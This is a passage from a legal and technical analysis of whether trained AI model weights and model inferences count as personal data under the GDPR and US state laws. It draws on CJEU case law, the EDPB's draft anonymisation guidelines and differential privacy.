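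The second finding went against the EDPS and the EDPB, which had intervened on the same side. But under the judgment (full text on Lexploria), the comments would be anonymous for Deloitte only if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in another way, such as by cross-checking with other data. The court also repeated a rule from *Scania*, a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers. If someone passes on data that are impersonal in themselves to a recipient who has reasonable means of identifying people, the data are personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for whoever passed them on.

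The judgment did not concern AI models, but one can apply its reasoning to them.

The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers and gives customers access through a chat window. It can run any prompt, switch off the filters and check the results against the training data if it has kept that data. This puts it in much the same position as the SRB, which held the key. Customers never receive the weights, but they see the answers and know the names of the people they ask about, so what they can work out counts against the developer too. Filters reduce what customers can obtain, but the developer's staff can still access the weights. The EDPB also wants regulators to consider this direct access, though it accepts that a model open only to employees may need different testing from a public one. A cloud company that stores encrypted weights and cannot run them is closer to Deloitte's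 position.

Publishing the weights makes it harder to claim that they are anonymous. Anyone can then run the model without the developer's filters, train it further and try new methods of extraction for years. If some of these people can reasonably identify individuals, the *Scania* rule suggests that the developer is making personal data available.

The position of a company that downloads the model is less clear. The court's reasoning protects a recipient that cannot identify anyone, but this company has a working model and only needs to type a name. Its best argument is Rosenthal's, that it has no reason to do so. But the court's examples of reasons to disregard a means of identification were legal prohibition and disproportionate effort, and typing a name normally involves neither. The company has a stronger case if the model reveals a detail only after further training or a long series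 of attacks.

Stalla-Bourdillon argues in *Identifiability, as a Data Risk* (2025) that, in earlier cases, the CJEU concentrated on how the parties were expected to use the data and did not expressly stress unintended recipients. The EDPB's test for models includes those recipients. A court that followed this narrower approach from the earlier cases might find a model anonymous for a company that uses it for one limited purpose, even if the same model would fail the EDPB's test.

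For now, it is up to the courts to decide whether model weights are personal data. The European Commission tried to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data so that the same data could be personal for one holder but not for another, but the proposal was rejected. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the rejection followed a joint opinion by the EDPB and the EDPS.

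### Is holding the weights processing?

Storage counts as processing, so storing weights that contain personal data seems to be processing too. HmbBfDI disagrees only because it thinks the weights contain no personal data.

Another difficulty is that the weights contain no record that anyone could look up or delete. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) concede that memorisation is therefore not storage in the ordinary sense. They still conclude that it is a form of processing and needs a legal justification, even if nobody extracts or discloses anything. In their view, the harm grows more serious as the information becomes accessible, moves into a different context or affects decisions about the person.

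KC and colleagues also describe a rival view, in which a memorised fact resembles data in a system that nobody has yet broken into, and the developer's duty is to keep the risk of extraction low. This comparison supports their own conclusion, because the GDPR requires a legal ground for keeping even a perfectly secure database.

Rosenthal objects that many people unknowingly have a language model on their computer, and that making them all controllers would be absurd. He considers it a mistake to ask whether a model is subject to data protection law, because the law imposes duties on people and organisations for what they do, and a model is an object. Moerel and Storm (2024) also call this "the wrong question" in the full title of *Do LLMs 'store' personal data?*. According to MoFo, the law firm where both work, their article discusses the Hamburg and Danish position and two conclusions drawn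 from it: that people's rights do not extend to the model, and that unlawful training does not make later use unlawful.

Rosenthal's example is less troubling than it looks. Someone who does not know that the model is there hardly decides what to do with it, so they would not be a controller. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities. Neither argument applies to a company that chooses a model and installs it on its servers.

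### California's answer

California partly answered the question with AB 1008, which the governor signed in September 2024. Under the amended California Consumer Privacy Act, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files, metadata and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". An earlier draft named "the model weights of artificial neural networks", as Francis and colleagues report, but the final text does not mention them.

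The amendment answers the objection that a jumble of numbers cannot be personal information. It is less clear about which part of an AI system contains that information. The statute does not define "system", which can include the interface, the filters and the connected services as well as the model. One of the bill's authors, the legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, found it "fascinating" that anyone would deny that models store private data (Bloomberg Tax). Yet the legislature's analysis concentrated on output. It suggested that a company could meet a deletion request by filtering inputs and outputs, leaving the person out of the training data, fine-tuning the model or changing its parameters directly. If filtering is enough, the company does not have to change the weights.

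California's wording also differs from the EDPB's test because it refers to what a system is capable of outputting, rather than how likely someone is to obtain the data by reasonable means. Taken alone, this wording could cover more models. But US privacy laws exempt much publicly available information, including a lot of what developers copy from the web, so the Californian rights may not apply to many of the facts in a model, even if it clearly fits the description. In Europe, a published fact remains personal data. Francis and colleagues expected California's attorney general and privacy agency to decide whether the law applies to the model itself.

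### If the answer is yes for a whole model

Nobody can separate the woman's diagnosis from the rest of the weights and regulate it alone, so anyone who copies the model also copies the diagnosis. Nolte and colleagues argue that if the model is personal data, every operation on it needs a legal ground, including uploading it to a public platform, downloading it, storing it and training it further. A company could still rely on legitimate interest, so frontier models would not become illegal, but the company would have to justify keeping and sharing the model as well as training it. Buying or licensing a model would bring obligations similar to those for buying a large database of personal information.

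People's rights would then extend to the weights. If the woman asked what the model held about her, the company would have no index to consult. Nolte and colleagues suggest it could run a set of prompts about her, or let her propose her own, and repeat them under different settings. It would have to warn her that the search would be incomplete and that some answers might be made up. Rosenthal's test with "Max" and "Maximilian" suggests that the result could depend on which form of her name the company used.

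If she asked for erasure, an output filter might not be enough, since the diagnosis would still be in the weights. The filter may also require the company to keep personal information about her in order to detect what to block.

These duties may not apply equally to everyone who has a copy of the model. In *EDPS v SRB*, the court said that a holder with no way to identify anyone cannot have duties that depend on identifying people (Lexploria). A developer could rarely claim that it has no way to identify anyone from its own model.

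A developer that unlawfully passes on a model would also risk liability for personal data that others extract from it. Nolte and colleagues cite Veale, Binns and Edwards for the view that such extraction would probably be a data breach and violate the GDPR's security principle. Fines for the most serious infringements can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

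The woman's diagnosis is also health data, one of the special categories of data whose processing is prohibited unless an exception applies. The CJEU applies this prohibition to a whole dataset if its sensitive and ordinary data can't be separated. If courts extended that rule to weights, a single memorised diagnosis could bring an entire model under the prohibition.

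## Telling general knowledge apart from information about one person

A language model can produce a woman's diagnosis because it memorised her forum post, or because she has just typed in symptoms that usually point to that illness. Only memorisation is a reason to call the weights personal data, so regulators need a way to tell the two cases apart. The most detailed official attempt is in the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which the board adopted on 7 July 2026. It took comments until 30 October and may still change the text.

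### The No Inference criterion

The draft treats data as anonymous if they meet all three of its criteria: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* considers No Inference the most relevant to trained models, because the other two mainly concern datasets with a separate record for each person.

An inference counts against anonymity only if it is both specific and meaningful. It is specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful as well, it must meet these conditions:

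- Using the inferred information could affect the person's rights and interests.
- The inference relies on the data under assessment.
- Nobody could obtain it from general knowledge or from data about the population at large.

The EDPB illustrates this with the statement "Green is a popular colour", from which someone might infer that Connor likes green. The conclusion about Connor is personal data, but the statement about green isn't, because the inference drew only on what people in general like. In another example, a bank finds in an anonymised set of old loans that people with certain attributes often fail to repay. It then uses this pattern to conclude that lending to a new applicant, who was never in the dataset, would be risky. The old loan data can still be anonymous. In both examples the criterion applies to the source of the conclusion, and the law may still regulate the conclusion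 itself.

Paragraph 82 extends this to AI models, which the EDPB describes as data aggregated to represent correlations in the original information. A model fails the criterion if a user can prompt it with additional information "to elicit new information about a particular individual" and the resulting inference is meaningful. A model therefore fails if it completes the woman's name with the diagnosis from her post, but not merely because it suggests diabetes to someone who describes constant thirst and weight loss, even if that user is identifiable and the suggestion is correct.

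If the data fail the criterion, the assessor must still examine whether anyone could really single out a person before deciding whether the data are personal. An inference violates the criterion only if it is reliable enough to act on. In one of the EDPB's examples, somebody estimates the salaries of everyone in a large organisation. This does not violate the criterion, because the method works for only one employee and there is no way to tell which. A chatbot that invents diagnoses for almost every name and gets one right would be in a similar position, unless users could recognise the true one, for instance because the answer stays the same when they repeat the question.

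### The case for leaving general knowledge out

The EDPB's distinction matches one that privacy researchers have long defended. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical research has established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr S smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk. The research was complete before he was born, so it cannot have used his data. Calling the conclusion a breach of his privacy would, in the paper's words, "define science to be a privacy attack".

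Bun and colleagues were answering a working paper by Kenny and colleagues, who had used US census data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and where they lived. The predictions were about as accurate with the Census Bureau's new privacy protection as with the older data, and Kenny and colleagues took this as a sign that the protection might be inadequate. Bun and colleagues replied that the predictor describes a relationship between surnames, places and ethnicity. A voter who moves across the country can get a different prediction, even though nothing on their census form has changed.

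This is a convincing account of where the information comes from, but it barely addresses harm. A landlord who correctly guesses a voter's ethnicity can discriminate against the voter whether the guess came from statistics or from a leaked form. Deleting the voter's form would not have prevented the statistical guess, because the statistics would be practically the same without it. Protecting the voter therefore requires regulating the making or use of such guesses. By the same reasoning, a language model's ordinary medical knowledge falls outside data protection law.

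### With and without her records

According to the EDPB, the best way to find out what an inference relies on is to trace how it was drawn. That is rarely possible with an opaque system such as a large model, so the draft offers a comparison (footnote 43) between the result of processing the original data and the result of processing a copy without any data about one person. For a language model, this means comparing two models trained in the same way, one with that person's data and one without. If an inference about the person works equally well with both, it does not come from that person's data.

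Suppose someone trained two such models to test for the woman's data and recorded how often each gave the diagnosis "type 1 diabetes". The numbers are invented.

| Prompt | With her records, A(D) | Without her records, A(D′) |
|---|---|---|
| Her name, followed by "has" | 90% | 2% |
| Her symptoms, without her name | 31% | 30% |

In the first row, the model relies almost entirely on her records. In the second, it would have reached nearly the same conclusion if she had never written anything. A difference of one percentage point might not even come from her data, because training involves chance, so even two models trained on identical data differ slightly. A careful tester would therefore train several models of each kind.

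The second row also shows why the comparison is with a model that lacks her records, not with what people knew before they used the model. An insurer who knew nothing about her might put her chance of type 1 diabetes below 1%. After entering her symptoms into the model, the insurer would put it at 31%. The insurer has learned a lot about her, but almost none of it from her records.

Footnote 44 of the draft requires the two versions to lead to a "significantly different" belief, one "on which an action could turn", but the draft gives no numerical threshold. An insurer would probably treat her differently if the figure were 90% rather than 2%, but not if it were 31% rather than 30%. Many real results would fall between these two cases.

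### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on the difference between the two versions. The Harvard Privacy Tools Project's *Differential Privacy* explains that the behaviour of a differentially private algorithm hardly changes when one person joins or leaves the dataset, however unusual that person's details are. Formally, a process A has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of results R,

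Pr[A(D) is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in R]

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. Developers achieve this by adding random noise, for example to each step of training. Many guarantees also allow a very small probability that the limit fails.

The definition limits what an attacker can learn about whether the woman's post was in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds after seeing the model are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities, which cannot exceed e^ε. If the attacker starts at 50%, the earlier odds are 1, and the greatest possible certainty is

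e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε)

With ε = 1, this is 2.718 ÷ 3.718, or about 73%.

| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

The same limit applies to the invented diagnoses, if the percentages are averages over many training runs. With ε = 1, her records could raise the first model's 2% to at most 5.4%. A rise from 2% to 90% is a factor of 45, which is possible only if ε is at least 3.8. A rise from 30% to 31% requires an ε of about 0.03.

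A differential privacy guarantee covers every person and inference at once, whereas the EDPB's comparison concerns one person and one inference. But the draft does not mention differential privacy, and *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* identifies no data protection authority that has set a value for ε. It reports guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that 0.1 generally gives strong protection. It also reports that many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and that protection at the upper end is not always meaningful. Whether a rise from 50% to 73% is "significant" in the EDPB's sense depends on what someone might do with the information, so the mathematics cannot settle it.

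### Cases that strain the distinction

Thousands of people have written about any president, so a model could still give a president's birthday if the developer removed everything the president had written from the training data. But footnote 43 requires removing all data about the person, and the EDPB's glossary allows one piece of information to belong to several people's records. The developer would therefore have to remove every article that mentions the birthday, whoever wrote it. The model could then give the right date only by chance, so the original model relies on data about the president.

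A developer might argue that a president's birthday is general knowledge in the everyday sense, but this reading would create an exception for public figures that the GDPR does not have. The draft leaves some room for it, because a footnote explains "population at large" but nothing defines "general knowledge". Public figures also appear in many documents, which weakens a differential privacy guarantee that covers only single documents. If each document is protected at ε = 0.1, a person who appears in 20 documents is protected only at ε = 2. An observer who starts out 50% certain that the person's data was used could then become up to 88% certain. For someone who appears in thousands of documents, the guarantee is practically worthless.

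Very small groups are easier to deal with. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the combined salary of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that a team of five of them costs €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. The published total relates to that engineer even though it is an aggregate, because without the engineer's record it would be €480,000 and the subtraction would yield nothing. Similarly, if a model has learned that all four partners of a named firm have been treated for alcoholism, it has learned information about each of them, even though the statement is worded as a generalisation. The draft requires a population to be a "large group" but gives no minimum size.

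The comparison can fail when information comes from a relative. Suppose a man has written under his own name that he has Huntington's disease, which each of his children has a 50% chance of inheriting. A user tells the model that a certain woman is his daughter and asks about her health. She has never written anything online, so the model puts her risk at 50% with or without her records. According to footnote 43, an inference that works equally well in both versions must come from the population at large, but this one comes from information about one man, her father. Differential privacy has a similar gap. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* notes that data about family members can reveal something about a person whom the guarantee was meant to protect.

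The model would still contain personal data about the father. To protect the daughter too, a regulator could use another part of the draft. Under that part, information about a relative also relates to a person if someone is likely to use it to evaluate that person. The father's post would then count as her data, and D′ would have to exclude it. The tester would need to know the family ties of everyone in the training set.

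Relatives' data can also make a person identifiable. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) describes a hospital that sends patients' genomes, with the names removed, to a research institute. Someone might identify a patient through a relative's genetic data, which neither the hospital nor the institute holds. The draft does not yet address this situation.

A novelist may post on a forum under a pseudonym. If a model recognises her style because it was trained on her novels, it relies on data about her, and a model trained without her writing could not name her. If a user instead pastes in the forum posts with one of her signed essays and asks whether the same person wrote them, the model can compare the texts using a general skill, and it would do so equally well if it had never been trained on her work. The answer exposes her just as badly, but the comparison gives no reason to treat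 the weights as her personal data. The risk is realistic, because *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* cites research finding that language models have made it feasible to link anonymous texts to their authors on a large scale.

D′ is also hard to build in her case, because the tester has to remove everything she wrote but may not know that the forum posts are hers. If they stay in D′, the test will understate how much the model relies on her writing.

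### Can anyone run the comparison on a frontier model?

Taken literally, the comparison requires training a second model from scratch for each person in the data, and no developer can retrain a frontier model millions of times. Testing a few typical people would not be enough, because the EDPB's standard must be met for everyone in the data.

A developer can approximate the comparison for many records at once by withholding a random part of the data from training and checking whether the model treats it differently from the rest. The result reveals little about any one person. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* works through a test that runs an attack on 1,000 training records and wrongly flags one record in a thousand. At least four records must be flagged before the result can be distinguished from chance. Even if the attack catches every record that the model exposes, the test is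 reliable only when about seven or more of the 1,000 are exposed. Averages can also hide the worst cases. In an experiment by Aerni and colleagues, which the paper cites, an attack identified 4% of the training records overall but the most exposed record 99.9% of the time.

Another method is to add records of invented people, known as canaries, to the training data. A developer could write 1,000 fictitious patient histories, train the model on a random half and then ask it about all 1,000. This needs only one training run and lets the developer compare the model's answers about records it was trained on with its answers about records it wasn't. Applying the results to real people requires assuming that the model treats them in the same way.

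Someone who has no access to the training data could instead replace the woman's name with hundreds of similar invented names. If the model gives the diagnosis 90% of the time for her name and 2% of the time for the others, her name is causing the difference, although the model may have learned the link from data about someone else with the same name. Some facts, such as phone numbers, need no comparison. The chance of guessing a random ten-digit number is one in ten billion, so a model that produces the right one must have got it from somewhere.

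The results of all these tests depend on whether the tester examines the weights or only the answers customers receive. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* points out that the draft does not specify which of the two counts as the data under assessment. If a filter blocks every statement about the woman's health, A(D) and A(D′) look identical in the chat window, even though only one set of weights contains her diagnosis.

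Paragraph 71 of the draft offers a rebuttable presumption for cases where neither tracing nor comparison is possible. The EDPB's example is aggregated data whose original dataset no longer exists. If the holder shows that an inference could have been drawn from general knowledge or from information about the population at large, the inference is presumed not to rely on the data unless someone proves otherwise.

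A developer could rely on this presumption for the woman's symptoms, because medical textbooks connect them with diabetes, but not for her name, which no textbook connects with anything. The presumption therefore separates the two rows of the invented example correctly, without any retraining.

Its weakness is that a model may have memorised something it could also have worked out. If the woman's symptoms are typical, a model that learned her diagnosis from her post may give the same answer as one that relies on general medical knowledge alone. She could try to rebut the presumption by extracting the post from the model, or by showing that the model is much more certain about her than about other people with the same symptoms. Paragraph 71 does not specify how much evidence she would need.

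The presumption also covers only one inference at a time, so a developer cannot use it to certify a whole model, which will receive an unlimited variety of prompts. The draft does not make clear whether a comparison counts as impossible when retraining is possible but far too expensive. If deleting the training data is enough to qualify, developers have a reason to delete it early, and the woman would lose the best evidence of what the model learned from her.

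## When a conclusion drawn about a person is regulated

Suppose a swimmer asks a language model about insulin pumps, and the model guesses that she has diabetes. The law may regulate that guess even if the model's weights are not her personal data. On the broadest reading of the GDPR, a conclusion about an identifiable person is that person's data even if it is based on other people's records or general statistics. The definition of personal data supports this reading because it covers "any information" relating to a person and makes no exception for inferred information.

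The CJEU has decided two cases on whether an assessment of someone is that person's data, and two later ones on whether ordinary facts count as sensitive because someone could deduce a sensitive trait from them. It has never ruled on a language model's guess about a person.

### Assessments as personal data

In the earliest case, *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), the CJEU rejected the broad reading. The dispute was about an internal note, called a minute, that Dutch immigration officers wrote on each application for a residence permit. The minute listed facts such as the applicant's name, nationality, ethnicity and religion, and then applied the law to the case. This legal analysis ranged from a few sentences to several pages, and might discuss whether the applicant's statements were credible. Until July 2009, applicants could get the minute on request. The minister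 ended the practice, partly because officers had begun to write down less of their internal discussion. YS, whose application had failed, demanded the minute under the right of access.

The CJEU held that the facts about the applicant were personal data but that the legal analysis "in itself" was not. At most, the analysis was information about how the authority had applied the law to the applicant's situation. The court relied on the purpose of the right of access, which is to let people check their data and have mistakes corrected. An applicant cannot correct a legal argument in the way they can correct a wrong date of birth.

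Three years later, the CJEU took a much wider view in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had asked the accountants' institute for all the data it held about him, but it withheld his script from an exam he had failed. The court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. "Any information" in the definition of personal data includes opinions and assessments, provided that they relate to the person by their content, purpose or effect. The comments related to Nowak in all three ways, because they evaluated his performance, existed to record that evaluation and could affect his entry into the profession. They could also be the examiner's personal data.

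The reasoning in the two cases is hard to reconcile. In *YS*, the court treated the applicant's inability to correct the analysis as a reason for not calling it personal data. In *Nowak*, the Irish regulator and government objected that the candidate would gain rights of access and correction, and the court replied that this could not affect whether the information was personal data. The results are easier to reconcile, because a legal analysis is largely about the law, while a comment on an exam is about the candidate. A model's guess that a user has diabetes resembles the comment, since it is only about the user.

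However, *Nowak* gives people only limited power to correct an assessment of them, even though it is their personal data. The CJEU said that accuracy depends on the purpose for which the data was collected. A wrong exam answer accurately records what the candidate knew, so the candidate can't have it corrected. The examiner's comments would be inaccurate if they failed to record what the examiner thought, or if two scripts had been mixed up. The court did not suggest that a candidate could have a comment corrected for being too harsh.

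A company could try the same argument with a model's guess, saying that "78% likely to have diabetes" accurately records what the model calculated, even if the user is healthy. That would be plausible if the company kept the figure only to check how its model performs. If it used the figure to set an insurance premium, the purpose would be to describe the user's health, and the user would have a much stronger claim that the figure was wrong.

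### Ordinary facts that reveal sensitive traits

Article 9 of the GDPR, on special categories of data, mostly matters for sensitive conclusions, including those drawn from ordinary data. For example, a partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but it may show that someone is gay.

That was the problem in the CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), usually known as *OT* after the applicant. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse, cohabitee or partner. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, the applicant had been penalised for not filing a declaration. The Lithuanian court pointed out that readers could deduce people's sexual orientation from the published names.

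The wording of the GDPR left some doubt about whether this was enough. Article 9 refers to data "revealing" political opinions or ethnic origin, but to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, had observed that "concerning" seems to require a more direct link. The CJEU treated the categories alike, noting that the GDPR defines health data as data that "reveal" someone's health status and that a narrow reading would undermine the stronger protection Article 9 provides. Publishing data that could indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation therefore counts as processing special-category data.

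The CJEU's *Lindenapotheke* (2024) extended this reasoning to shopping. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines on Amazon. Customers entered their name, delivery address and product details. A rival pharmacist sued for unfair competition, arguing that customers had no guarantee of being able to consent to the use of their health data. Germany's Federal Court of Justice was unsure whether the orders were health data, because customers might be buying for somebody else. The Advocate General thought the orders were not health data, according to Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision*.

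The CJEU disagreed with its adviser because an order links a medicine, and so the conditions it treats, with a person the seller can identify. The order counts as health data if someone could learn about that person's health from it through "collation or deduction". The seller may still process orders with the customer's explicit consent, or where an exception for healthcare applies. The court also allowed member states to let competitors sue over breaches of these rules, so a company may face a claim even if no customer complains.

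*OT* and *Lindenapotheke* support a broad rule that personal data fall into a special category if someone could deduce a protected trait from them. The rule applies to the information used in the deduction, whether or not anybody has recorded the result. If the swimmer asks about insulin pumps while logged in under her own name, her message links her with a medical device much as a pharmacy order does. The chat service may therefore be handling health data as soon as the message arrives, before the model has represented anything about her.

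A leaked draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus would have kept the strict protection only for data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, which would have reversed *OT*. The Commission dropped this change from its final proposal, and the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

### How far the broad rule reaches

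The court has not said how probable a conclusion must be. In *Lindenapotheke*, it was enough that the medicines were for the customers themselves "with a certain degree of probability". Suppose that 2% of a shop's customers have a certain illness, that 20% of those customers buy a particular cream, and that 1% of the others buy it too. The probability that a buyer has the illness is

(0.02 × 0.20) ÷ (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 29%

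The purchase makes the illness more than 14 times as likely, yet most buyers don't have it. One could argue that this is health data, because the GDPR's preamble lists "disease risk" as an example. The CJEU quoted that passage in *AR v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2026), a case about published doping bans. But if any change in probability made data sensitive, nearly all personal data would qualify, since a first name or a postcode slightly changes the odds that someone has a particular religion or ethnic origin. People have already relied on fairly remote deductions. ICTRecht's *Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes a Dutch complaint against a card-only cinema. The complainant argued that payment records could reveal visitors' beliefs through the films they had chosen.

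A sensible threshold would depend on whether anyone might treat the person differently because of the conclusion, similar to the approach in the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation. The court has not adopted such a threshold for special categories of personal data.

The CJEU has been much clearer about accuracy. It held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether it concerns the customer or another person. If a healthy man orders medicine to his mother's address, the order may reveal something about her health. Similarly, the swimmer's message does not fall outside Article 9 merely because she turns out to design pumps for a living.

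The court also said in *Lindenapotheke*, citing its earlier ruling against Meta, that it doesn't matter whether the company is looking for sensitive information. This is easy to accept for a pharmacist, who has to connect the medicine with the customer to deliver it, but harder to apply to an archive of billions of chat messages in which nobody has looked for illnesses. Neither case shows how the rule would work for data that seem harmless until someone analyses them.

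The law can also apply when nobody has drawn the conclusion. In *OT*, nothing indicated that the applicant had ever filed the declaration, so the public had no partner's name to draw conclusions from. The court still ruled on what publication would mean. It was enough that the data could support the conclusion, but the court did not specify whose ability to draw it counts. Anyone can look up what a medicine treats, but a statistical model may find a link between writing style and illness that no human reader would notice. If the abilities of such models count, an unchanged archive of messages could become health data when a better model comes out.

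The cases leave open whether a conclusion counts as information if it exists only inside a machine, because the assessments in *YS* and *Nowak* were written documents that people could read. The GDPR covers automated processing, and other processing only if the data belong in a filing system. An examiner's private opinion of a candidate is therefore outside the law until someone writes it down or enters it into a computer. This rule does not exclude a model's guess, because the model reaches it by automated processing.

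### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects people poorly against conclusions drawn about them. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because, even when an inference counts as personal data, the rights to see, correct, delete or object to it are weaker in practice than for facts that people have supplied themselves. They see *YS* and *Nowak* as part of the problem, because the court left the question of whether an assessment is sound largely to other areas of law.

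Their proposed right would apply to "high-risk" inferences. These either damage privacy or reputation, or are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. A company would have to justify such an inference before relying on it. Suppose an insurer wanted to use people's chat messages to guess whether they have diabetes. It would have to explain:

- why chat messages are an acceptable source for this guess
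- why the guess is relevant to setting premiums, and acceptable for that purpose
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

After the insurer had used the guess, the swimmer could challenge it as unreasonable, for example by showing that people who design pumps ask the same questions.

The main addition to existing law is that the insurer would have to defend the reasoning itself. The GDPR already requires fairness and accuracy, and Article 22 restricts some automated decisions, but a person who objects to a conclusion may first have to show that it led to a decision Article 22 covers. The CJEU has narrowed this gap since 2019. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Its rulings in *OT* and *Lindenapotheke* also made it harder to infer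 sensitive information from apparently harmless data. None of these rulings gives people a general right to challenge a conclusion as unreasonable.

Companies can object that explaining their methods would expose trade secrets, a conflict that Wachter and Mittelstadt discuss at length. Proving reliability may also require the insurer to collect more health data than before, because it needs a group of people whose diagnoses it knows to show that its guesses about diabetes are accurate. Even a reliable method can still be objectionable. An insurer that identified diabetics correctly 99% of the time would easily pass the statistical test, so the decision would depend on what is "acceptable", and people disagree about that.

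In the United States, a law against drawing certain conclusions could also conflict with freedom of speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing to doctors, and said that creating and disseminating information counts as speech. It is uncertain whether this protects a conclusion that a company's computer produces but nobody communicates.

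The greatest difficulty with a general-purpose model is that nobody has a list of its inferences. An insurer chooses to estimate the risk of diabetes and can defend that choice in advance, but a chatbot's developer has not chosen to estimate whether the swimmer is ill and may not know that the model does so. The proposed right therefore suits companies that use a model's conclusions for a particular purpose. It could also cover a sufficiently invasive guess that never leaves the model, but the developer would first have to find that guess.

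### Regulating use and harm

Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that special categories are the wrong starting point, because nobody has a coherent theory of which data belong in them and their boundaries are too blurred to be useful. His strongest argument is about inference. If data are sensitive whenever someone could deduce something sensitive from them, and modern algorithms can deduce sensitive traits from most data, the special categories will eventually include nearly all data. Most organisations would then be breaking the law every day, and regulators would have to choose whom to pursue. Solove proposes regulating how organisations use personal data instead, with protection in proportion to the harm and risk.

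*Lindenapotheke*, decided the same year, makes this concern more pressing because the court set no minimum probability and disregarded the seller's aim. Under Solove's approach, regulators would look at whether someone used the guess that the swimmer is diabetic to refuse her insurance, target her with advertising or expose her to her employer. It would matter little whether a model represents her as diabetic.

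Defenders of the categories can reply that harmful uses are often invisible. The swimmer sees a higher premium but not the reason for it, so she cannot complain about the guess behind it. A rule that applies as soon as a company handles health data does not depend on her finding out. The CJEU also considers that processing sensitive data can itself be a serious interference with privacy. On that view, a company that compiles a list of gay employees wrongs them even if it never dismisses anyone.

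This reply is convincing for a list that a company made on purpose and can consult, but weaker for a model's passing guess, which nobody can consult without special effort. Solove's approach takes account of risk, so it would also let a regulator treat compiling such a list as dangerous before anyone misuses it. But regulators would have to assess risk case by case, and companies would know less about their duties in advance. The category rule has been losing its advantage in predictability, because after *Lindenapotheke* companies can't easily tell which of their data are sensitive.

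### Laws that name inferences

Some newer laws expressly mention inferences, including California's Consumer Privacy Act, Washington State's My Health My Data Act and two bans in the EU's AI Act. These laws restrict different steps.

| Provision | Drawing the conclusion | Storing it | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy act | No general restriction | People can ask to see it if it belongs to a profile | People can opt out of its sale and limit some uses of sensitive information |
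| Washington's health data act | Needs consent, unless necessary for a service the person requested | Same rule, plus a right to deletion | Sharing and selling have their own permission rules |
| AI Act, emotions | Banned at work and in education, with exceptions | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| AI Act, biometric traits | Banned for the listed traits, with exceptions | No separate rule | No separate rule |

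California's statute lists inferences as a type of personal information if a business draws them from other listed information to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, behaviour, attitudes, intelligence or other traits. In 2022, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion on whether people may see inferences about them that a business generated itself and never showed anyone. Bonta concluded that they may, even if the inferences rely on public records that the business would not have to disclose, unless the business can show that an exception applies. The business need not reveal the algorithm behind an inference if the algorithm is a trade secret. The opinion is advisory, though courts usually give such opinions weight.

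The law therefore covers an inference that a business keeps to itself, but probably not one that exists only within the model. The chatbot's guess about the swimmer becomes part of a profile if the business saves "probably diabetic" to her account. If the model only uses the guess to word its answer, it is hard to argue that the business has created a profile. The right to deletion is also narrower than the right to see an inference, because it applies only to information that the business collected from the consumer.

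California also differs from the CJEU in taking a business's purpose into account. Consumers can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information, but not if the business handles it without the purpose of inferring characteristics about them. A Californian pharmacy that used orders only to send out medicines could rely on that exception, whereas the German pharmacist's purpose made no difference in *Lindenapotheke*.

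Washington's act, passed in 2023, goes further than California's on health. Its definition of consumer health data includes information that a business derives from non-health data to associate a person with a health condition, and it expressly mentions inferences made by machine learning. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that calculates a pregnancy score from shopping records. The score is protected, although the purchase records might not be if the retailer hadn't used them to infer anything about health. The act also defines "collect" to include "infer" and "derive", so a business may need consent before it makes such an inference. Consumers can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

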